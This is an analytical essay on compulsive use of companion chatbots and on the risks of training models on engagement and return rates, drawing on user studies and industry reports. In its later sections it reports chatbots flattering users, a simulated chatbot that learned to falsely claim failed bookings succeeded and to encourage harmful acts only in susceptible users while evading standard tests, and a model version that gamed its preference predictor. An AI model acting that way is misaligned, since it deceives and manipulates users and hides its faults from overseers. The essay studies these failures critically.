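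Even if researchers measured enjoyment, users who quit would distort the results in a different way. Suppose 50 users rate their chats at 80 and another 50 rate them at 40, for an average of 60. If 40 of the dissatisfied users quit, the average among those who remain rises to about 73, though nobody enjoys the chats more than before. A survey of current users, or a company's satisfaction score, would make the product appear to be improving. To detect falling enjoyment, researchers would have to keep surveying people after they quit.

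### Records of what people typed

Usage records don't rely on users' memory, and they can cover far more people than a survey. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), from OpenAI, researchers used automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues in conversations. Most sampled users had fairly neutral or task-oriented conversations, but emotional cues were frequent among a small group of very heavy users.

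When use is this uneven, averages are a poor guide to the heaviest users, who matter most here. Suppose 1% of users send 100 emotional messages a week and everyone else sends one. The 1% account for about half of all emotional messages, although the average is only about two per user. A change that helped most users slightly and harmed the heaviest ones badly could leave the average almost unchanged.

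Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined conversations that Character.AI and Replika users had donated to research. Use was also very uneven in this sample, with donors contributing a mean of 439 turns of conversation but a median of 47. The team looked for 14 kinds of behaviour that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot on important judgements, and recorded signs of actual harm separately.

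At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and signs of harm appeared in 10.5%. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because only 9.8% of users' messages contained such a behaviour. If each message independently had a 9.8% chance of containing one, about 64% of conversations with just ten user messages would include at least one. The harm figure is more informative because it shows that the behaviours often occurred without visible damage. However, people don't necessarily tell a chatbot that they have missed work because of it.

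The records also cover too little time to show enjoyment fading. Among donors whose files had usable dates, the median history spanned a tenth of a day. The team left out 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a character's feelings may not be the user's own. That was sensible, but role-play may be among the most compulsive uses.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2026), an earlier study by the Character.AI team, surveyed 1,131 users and collected 464,687 messages from 237 of them who agreed to donate their chats, an average of almost 2,000 each. Researchers can therefore compare what these users said about their use with what they did. But only about a fifth of the participants donated, and those with embarrassing chats had a good reason to refuse.

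Message records show neither the urge a person feels before opening the app nor the pleasure of reading a reply. But companies also have records of accounts being deleted and recreated, which bear on compulsion. Someone who deletes an account and creates a new one a few days later has tried to stop and failed, or at least changed their mind. If the same person does this five times, it is hard to believe they simply changed their mind each time. We would learn more about compulsive use by counting such cases than by measuring total minutes of use again.

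### Three patterns on Reddit

Reddit users describe these failed attempts in detail. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments, drawn from 14 Reddit forums, in which people reported addictive use of AI chatbots, and distinguished three patterns.

- In *escapist role-play* (125 entries), the person becomes immersed in stories and fictional worlds. Some already had a problem with excessive daydreaming, and the chatbot made their daydreams more vivid.
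- In *pseudosocial companionship* (86 entries), the person becomes attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Loneliness was a common theme.
- In an *epistemic rabbit hole* (13 entries), the person can't stop asking questions, often while believing that this is productive.

The remaining entries didn't clearly fit any of the three groups. Anna would probably belong to the second. However, research on companionship may have drawn too much attention to people like her, since role-play was more common.

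Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% conflict with other parts of life and 23% relapse. Tolerance, the component that comes closest to declining enjoyment, does not appear among the reported symptoms.

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17 in the Character.AI forum. The most common theme, in 19% of posts, was frustration with their own use. About 5% described quitting and coming back. The posts classed as tolerance mostly described use that had grown from casual beginnings, and only five described needing more time or deeper involvement to stay satisfied. Increased use can mean that each hour gives less pleasure, but it can also mean that the person has found an activity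 they love.

These percentages can't be used to estimate how common a problem is among users, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", which made contented users unlikely to be included. The figures could also understate how often a symptom occurs among those who did post, because nobody asked them about specific symptoms. For example, a teenager who wrote about lost sleep may also have relapsed without mentioning it.

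### Returning without pleasure, and returning for it

A few posts fit the idea of wanting without liking quite well. One teenager missed their bot and felt anxious whenever they were offline, but felt bad during the chats because the character was fake. Another said the app kept them on it for hours and made them feel terrible. Both seem to have returned to chatting even though it gave them little pleasure at the time.

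Many other posts describe strong pleasure. A person in the study by Shen and colleagues wrote that AI chats were the only thing that still excited them, and that they reinstalled the app each time they deleted it. Someone else downloaded a chatbot in a doctor's waiting room, enjoyed a violent role-play for 25 minutes, then felt guilty and sick and removed the app. That person liked the chat while it lasted but judged it very badly afterwards, which Kahneman would describe as high experienced utility and low remembered utility.

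One of the teenagers asked whether spending so much time on Character.AI was really bad if it brought them joy. If the joy is real, the objection has to be that they are giving up something else, such as sleep or friendships, or that they themselves want to do something else.

Posts in which users describe enjoying their chats count against the claim that enjoyment has faded, but they are compatible with incentive sensitisation, which allows liking to stay high. A person who loves the chats and can't stop might have an amplified urge, or the enjoyment alone might explain the use. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether the urge had grown faster than the pleasure, which people rarely report in a post.

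To protect people's privacy, both teams paraphrased the posts they published, which is another reason not to read too much into the wording. Paraphrasing was right for teenagers' confessions, but it may lose a distinction as fine as the one between craving a chat and looking forward to it.

Accounts of quitting are more revealing, because they show what happened when circumstances changed. In 17 of the posts, teenagers said they had stopped or cut down because Character.AI had become too censored. One had spent over ten hours a day on the site, but lost interest and stopped after new restrictions made it less enjoyable. This was a natural devaluation test, and that person's use seems to have followed liking. People who kept using the site after it got worse had less reason to write about quitting, so we can't tell from these posts how common either reaction was.

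In another 18 posts, use fell after people made friends, started a relationship or became busy with other things. One user wrote that the urge went away once they were spending more time with friends. Relief from loneliness explains this better than a sensitised urge, which should come back whenever the person sees the right cue.

The posts that Shen and colleagues studied also describe attempts to quit. Cutting down or deleting the app to break the habit helped 13 people and failed 15. Among people who used chatbots for role-play, 18 of the 19 who took up a substitute, such as writing stories or a hobby, found it helpful. Making real connections helped all four people who tried it in the companionship group and none of the three in the role-play group. The numbers are tiny, and people whose substitute failed may have given up on it without posting. But if a substitute that meets the same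 need usually works, that need probably drives the use more than a specific urge for the chatbot does.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes take away a companion that the user did not choose to give up. In 2023, for example, some Replika users grieved over the loss of the app's role-play feature. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers.

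The teenagers on Character.AI reacted to smaller losses in much the same way. One was hurt when several favourite characters were deleted, but admitted that the dependence had been very unhealthy. Another was afraid to sleep before an update in case their "lover" was gone by morning. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, examined 17,053 quotations from posts that a classifier had identified as relevant to teenagers, and they report guilt, obligation and grief even among people who knew well that they were talking to a machine.

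Grief on this scale shows that people were attached, but not that their use was compulsive. People also grieve when they lose something they sought out willingly, such as a friend who moves abroad or a favourite café that closes. The sadness measure in the four-week trial has the same weakness.

Demanding a product back is slightly better evidence of wanting, because it takes effort. But the people who wanted GPT-4o back could have been right that they would enjoy it more than its replacement. Their later use would be more informative. Suppose two Replika users grieve over a character whose personality has changed. One tries the new version, finds it cold and leaves. The other comes back every night for months, is disappointed each time and wishes she could stop. Only the second user shows wanting that has outlasted liking, though she may be waiting for the company to restore the old character,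 as companies sometimes do.

Some of the teenagers tried other sites and were dissatisfied because the character they cared about wasn't there. This fits attachment to one character better than a general craving for chatbots, which any reasonably good substitute should satisfy. Character.AI's account-deletion message, which warns users that they will lose "the love that we shared", seems designed to exploit such attachment. One user found this manipulative, understandably, since a person who has decided to leave must first confirm the loss of a relationship.

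### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Critics of the addiction label have a good case. The 2026 review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, found no proof of a distinct addiction. Other critics say that there is too little evidence of damage to people's lives, and that questionnaires modelled on drug abuse can classify enthusiasm as a disorder.

Shen and colleagues agree that researchers should avoid treating ordinary behaviour as an illness, but argue that this caution may leave real problems undiagnosed. They cite posts about neglected schoolwork and repeated failures to quit as examples of the harm that critics say is missing. They also note that experts have continued to dispute gaming disorder since the World Health Organization recognised it, so disagreement doesn't show that a problem is imaginary.

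The posts are enough to reject the claim that nobody suffers. In the teenagers' posts, people describe skipped classes, lost friendships and weeks with 89 hours of screen time, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss all of this as enthusiasm. The posts are much weaker evidence for a distinct addiction. Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction, kept those in which people reported being addicted, and used Griffiths's components to guide their coding of symptoms, so they were very likely to find those components. The posts also can't show whether the chatbot caused the trouble or whether something else, such as depression, caused both the trouble and the chatting. Several of the teenagers began using Character.AI heavily after a breakup or while they were already depressed.

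Namvarpour and colleagues use the same six components but prefer the word "overreliance". That seems wise for now, particularly with teenagers, who may take a diagnosis from a Reddit thread too seriously. But a person who has reinstalled an app ten times may find it easier to get help for an addiction than for overreliance.

Both sides could accept the same test. Researchers would interview a random sample of heavy users, including those who have never complained about their use, and find out how many had tried to stop, what happened when they did, and what harm their use had done them. If most of those who struggled had been equally unable to control their drinking, gaming or gambling, it would seem doubtful that chatbot addiction is a separate condition. If many had never had trouble with anything else, the critics' position would be harder to defend.

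## Engagement as a training target

If a company trains its chatbot to bring people back, every return counts as a success, even when someone has deleted the app and is reinstalling it for the tenth time. The chatbot then becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did before the person returned. Several companies have trained or selected chatbots partly on engagement, and people then chatted for longer or returned more often. The companies have published much less about whether people enjoyed the chats more.

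### How engagement gets into a model

Engagement can influence a chatbot at three stages:

- In *training*, the model writes replies, a scoring rule called a *reward* rates them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward can depend on whether users carried on, approved or came back.
- As a *filter*, engagement decides which reply the user sees. The chatbot drafts several answers to each message, and a second model picks the one most likely to keep the user interested.
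- In an *A/B test*, the company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and releases the one that does best.

A company could truthfully say that it doesn't train on engagement and still use engagement to choose which model to release. If the candidates differ a little in clinginess and the company usually picks the clingier one, the product will grow clingier over successive releases.

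Returning to a chatbot is a choice, so training that rewards returns rewards decision utility. In Anna's free half-hour, a chat would give her 4 units of pleasure and a call to a friend would give her 6. A developer could get her to open the app by making the chat worth more than 6. A well-timed message from her character would also work, without improving the chat, if it pushed the multiplier κ above 1.5. So would a chatbot that flattered her until talking to friends felt like hard work and the call was worth less than 4. The company would record the same return in all three cases, but only the first gives her a better half-hour. The other two can happen without anyone intending them, because training reinforces whatever came before a return.

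Rewarding long conversations carries a similar risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs in which some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They also lasted longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Romance may not have caused the extra length, since people who are already absorbed may both flirt more and stay longer. A reward for length would still reinforce the romantic replies, along with everything else in those conversations.

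### Chai's experiments

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built an engagement filter for the app. The company used GPT-J, a small language model by current standards, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The model drafted four replies to each message, a second model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

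The scoring model learned from users' behavior in earlier conversations, which cost far less than paying people to rate replies. A reply counted as engaging under one rule if the user kept talking after it, and under another if the user didn't ask the chatbot to replace it. The researchers tested each rule's filter on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one that had no filter.

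| What the filter predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in the share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| the user won't ask for a replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The percentages are relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 without a filter, the best filter would have raised that to about 13%.

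The filter that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back. A person who asks for a replacement is dissatisfied with the reply, so the second filter came closer to measuring liking. It kept about twice as many extra users as the first, which is some evidence that people return to what they enjoy. Each filter's margin of error was around 4.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than it looks.

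Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. Their closest test of that assumption used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. A filter that predicted the top rating, four stars, had no detectable effect on conversation length, while filters that predicted at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9–10%. The top rating carried little information because 84% of rated replies got it, and avoiding bad replies may matter more than writing wonderful ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that engagement is separate from liking. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to the quality of replies. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

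### Predicting who will return

Since then, some developers have begun to predict directly whether users will return. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that reads a finished conversation with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, and estimates the probability that the user will come back. Ash's developers would rather track symptoms of depression, but people tire of questionnaires, and those who stop answering may differ from those who continue. The app logs returns automatically. The developers combine predicted return with other signals and say that it isn't their objective.

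Whether users return is an awkward measure of recovery, because someone who has recovered may have no reason to come back. It suits entertainment better. Pinterest's engineers reward recommendations that lead to deeper sessions and new interests, and also account for signs of negative engagement. A/B tests in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) showed gains in engagement and retention.

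The chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, was built for engagement from the start. Engagement rose strongly over nine months of successive versions, but it fell with version V12, even though the model that the developers used to predict people's preferences rated V12's replies as better 70.7% of the time. Training had apparently fitted V12 to the predictor instead of to users' actual preferences. The developers now treat a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

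They could catch this mistake because they measured engagement as well as predicted preference. A later version that raised engagement but lowered enjoyment would have passed the same checks.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

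OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small increase in the weight given to user approval can be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. Suppose the candid reply scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on user approval, while the flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 7.2 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. The ranking changes when approval reaches about 29% of the weight.

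Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in the A/B test liked it. In the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that return rates had become an important measure at the company by then. Four employees told them that people in the test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

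The update is not a clear case of wanting without liking, because both measures favoured the same version. The complaints came within a weekend from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. The update is better evidence that a company can measure both approval and return and still be misled if it measures them early. OpenAI's first explanation, which a user quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

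User preferences had shaped GPT-4o before April too. Sam Schechner and colleagues report in the *Wall Street Journal* (reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. Someone who worked on the model said daily use had risen by a "wow" amount.

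### What OpenAI says it optimises

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, since this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

Giving up time spent as a measure removes the company's incentive to prolong conversations. But someone who can't stop checking the app still counts as a success, because they return every day. OpenAI's inference that people return because the product is useful is reasonable for someone who comes back to fix a spreadsheet, but much weaker for someone who comes back to be comforted.

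Competition has made daily use more important to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in December chief executive Sam Altman asked for "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* later reported record numbers of daily and weekly users.

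### Training that finds susceptible users

The GPT-4o update flattered users so openly that they noticed within days. A chatbot that manipulated only the users who responded to manipulation would be harder to detect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes one produced in a simulation.

Researchers began with a small version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users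 who wanted to take drugs or steal.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users independent-minded and left only a small share who would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

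Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

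No real people took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiment shows what training can find if such users exist, but not how many there are.

A thumbs-up also reflects liking more than wanting. A user may enjoy a conversation in which a therapy chatbot approves of their relapse, so training on momentary approval instead of return visits would not protect everyone.

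Rewarding a chatbot when users return could have the same selective effect if a few users are especially prone to a growing urge to use it. Suppose people use a chatbot three days a week on average, and a new version moves 2% of them from three days to seven without changing anyone else's use. Daily active users would rise by 2.7%, more than half the increase OpenAI called for in its memo. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million people then using it each week.

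### Comparing two versions of an app

A company that measures enjoyment still has to decide how to weigh it against frequency of use. Suppose it tests two versions of a companion app. People use version A six days a week and rate their enjoyment of those evenings at 50. They use version B four days a week and rate those evenings at 65.

| Target | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
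| Days returned | 6 | 4 | A |
| Average enjoyment on days of use | 50 | 65 | B |
| Total enjoyment on days of use | 300 | 260 | A |
| Total for the whole week, if an evening without the app is worth 55 | 355 | 425 | B |

Total enjoyment on days of use seems fair, since it counts both how often people use the app and how much they like it. But it treats an evening without the app as worth nothing. To include those evenings, let d be the number of days of use, e the enjoyment on each and w the value of an evening without the app. The week is then worth

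de + (7 − d)w = 7w + d(e − w)

Without the app, the user's week would total 7w. Each evening with the app changes that total by e − w, the difference between the evening and its alternative. For version A this is −5, so six evenings make the week 30 points worse. For version B it is +10, so four evenings make the week 40 points better.

The right choice depends on the user. If w is below 20, version A is better, because even a mediocre chat is a great improvement on the alternative. This might be true for someone who is housebound and alone. Choosing a version by its average over all users could therefore give the loneliest users the wrong one.

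Training directly on e − w would be a mistake, because the app can change w. Suppose months with version A leave Anna more isolated, so that an evening without it is now worth 40. Her chats, still rated at 50, seem to add 10 points each. But her week is worth 340, whereas it would be worth 385 if she had never installed the app and still had seven evenings at 55. The chatbot's score would have risen because it made the rest of her life worse. To avoid this, the company would have to estimate w from similar people who don't use the app, or from users who have been away from it for a long time.

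### When coming back shows value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants to make its users happy but can see only their behaviour. In their model, what people choose in the moment can conflict with what they want on reflection. Users can then have long sessions that do them very little good, and a series of changes to the platform can keep raising engagement until people abruptly quit.

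A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how both can happen. Anna plans ten exchanges with the app, each worth 1 unit to her on reflection. After that she wants to stop, but with probability p an impulse carries her into one more exchange, then with the same probability into another. The expected number of extra exchanges is

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

Each one costs her 1 unit of sleep, so an evening with the app is worth 10 − p/(1 − p).

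| p | Average exchanges per evening | Value of the evening to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 21.5 | −1.5, so she deletes the app |

As the developer makes the app harder to put down, Anna's conversations grow from 11 exchanges to 19, but she loses nearly all the benefit. One more small change of this kind would make her quit the app. If the developer had instead given her 15 worthwhile exchanges and left p at 0.5, she would have averaged 16 exchanges and gained 14 units. Kleinberg and his co-authors conclude more generally that changes that raise engagement can make users either more or less happy.

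Defenders of return rates argue that people abandon what disappoints them, so a company that tracks whether users return over months, rather than how many minutes they spend, should see whether its product is worth having. Some evidence supports this. Most people in the Replika trial stopped using it once nobody was paying them, and Chai kept more users by filtering out unsatisfying replies than by filtering for long conversations.

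But even in the example, Anna's return is only a rough measure of the app's value to her, because she keeps the app whether it is worth 9 units or 1. The argument also assumes that she decides calmly whether to come back. If a lit screen at midnight can make her open the app, or reinstall it, she may keep returning even when its value to her is well below zero.

Whether users return is therefore a good guide when they use a chatbot for a definite purpose, can soon tell whether it worked and can easily switch to another. Someone who gets three wrong spreadsheet formulas in a row will go elsewhere. It is a poor guide when cues trigger use, when the harm comes later, or when leaving means losing a character with months of shared history. Companion chatbots often meet these three conditions, though not for every user.

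### Alternative targets and how they fail

*Ratings after weeks of use* would correct for novelty, which matters because early ratings in the four-week trial overstated how much people later approved of the warm chatbot. Their main weakness as a reward is that they give little information about any particular reply. If Anna gets 30 replies a night for 20 nights and then gives one rating, that rating covers 600 replies. Developers would be tempted to train a second model to predict the late rating from early conversations, and a chatbot could learn to fool that model as V12 did. The company would also have to keep surveying people who had quit.

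A company could ask people whether their time was well spent, which allows for conversations that are worthwhile but not pleasant. But endings weigh heavily in people's memories, so a chatbot trained on the answers might learn to end dull conversations with a warm goodbye. Asking the next morning, outside the chat, about a randomly chosen session would help.

Limits that users set for themselves show what they want on reflection, so overriding one reveals a conflict. A company could compare versions of its chatbot by how often users override their limits. This measure misses anyone who never sets a limit, and it is easy to game because the chatbot could persuade users to raise their limits or the company could hide the setting. OpenAI's break reminders are much weaker than self-set limits. They appear during long sessions and offer a button to keep chatting, so they don't commit users to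 any plan.

*Random breaks*, which assign volunteers at random to stop using the app for several weeks or to continue, are the best way to estimate w. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, about the size found for leaving Facebook, would take around 4,400 people per group. Chai's retention tests had at least 10,000 per group, so large companies could easily run such a study, though not for every update. Volunteers may also be the people who find stopping easiest.

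Tracking wanting and liking separately would show whether a new version of a chatbot makes the two diverge. Kirk and colleagues showed that researchers can do this with short questions over a month, although sadness at the end of a conversation is a doubtful measure of wanting. Companies should use the results to detect problems, not as a training reward. Training a chatbot to maximise liking minus wanting would penalise it even when users reasonably look forward to something they enjoy. A wonderful app with both at 80 would score 0, while a dull one with liking at 50 and wanting at 40 would score 10.

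Testing whether a model encourages dependence does not require human users. Some existing tests examine single replies or short, friendly dialogues. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play four characters, including a recently widowed retiree, who became steadily more attached to the chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. They tested eight models from four companies and compared the results with conversations in which the character stayed detached. When the character treated the chatbot as a person, bonded with it and depended on it all at once, six of the eight models reinforced the relationship significantly more than in the detached conversations.

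Two other language models assigned the scores. They broadly agreed on which chatbots were worst but reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. One of them had also played the characters. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any effect. Models from the same company scored alike, which suggests that a company's training choices affect the scores and that the company could change those choices.

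A developer can run such a test before release, before any user is harmed. But it measures how a chatbot replies to an invented person, not what real people want or enjoy. It could also miss rare problems, since a chatbot that misbehaves with 2% of users, like the model Williams and colleagues trained, could behave perfectly with four test characters.

None of these measures would be safe as the only target. A combination would be harder to game, especially if the company kept some measures out of training and used them only to decide whether to release a version. A chatbot can't easily learn to pass a test that never affects its reward, although a company that tries enough versions will eventually find one that passes by luck.

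### The charge of paternalism

Many users would object that a company should not decide which of their choices to respect. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one user told Altman that the strong bonds people had formed with it should count as a success. Fortune (2026) reports that users protested again over the plan to retire the model permanently in February 2026. By OpenAI's figures, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune puts at about 100,000 people. They had kept choosing it for months even though a newer model was available.

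The persistence of these GPT-4o users deserves some weight. They had used the model long enough for the novelty to fade, and many could explain what they valued in it. Calling their use compulsive should require evidence that they enjoyed it little or had tried to stop, and daily use alone shows neither. Developers can also be wrong about what is good for people. If users find an expert-approved chatbot cold, they may switch to a less careful competitor.

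However, the objection applies much better to some measures than to others. Taking away a model or locking an adult out at midnight overrides a choice, but if a company declines to train on return rates, Anna can still open the app whenever she likes. The company has to train its chatbot on something, and rewarding it for return visits favors Anna's wish to pick up the phone at 12:40 a.m. over her earlier plan to be asleep by midnight.

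Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is a good but incomplete answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that no single default can suit 500 million people a week, and ChatGPT now offers a choice of personalities. But a user who picks a friendly character hasn't agreed to messages timed for when they are lonely. A company could ask users at lunchtime whether they want those messages and how late they want to be able to chat, then keep to their answers at midnight and let them change their minds the next day.
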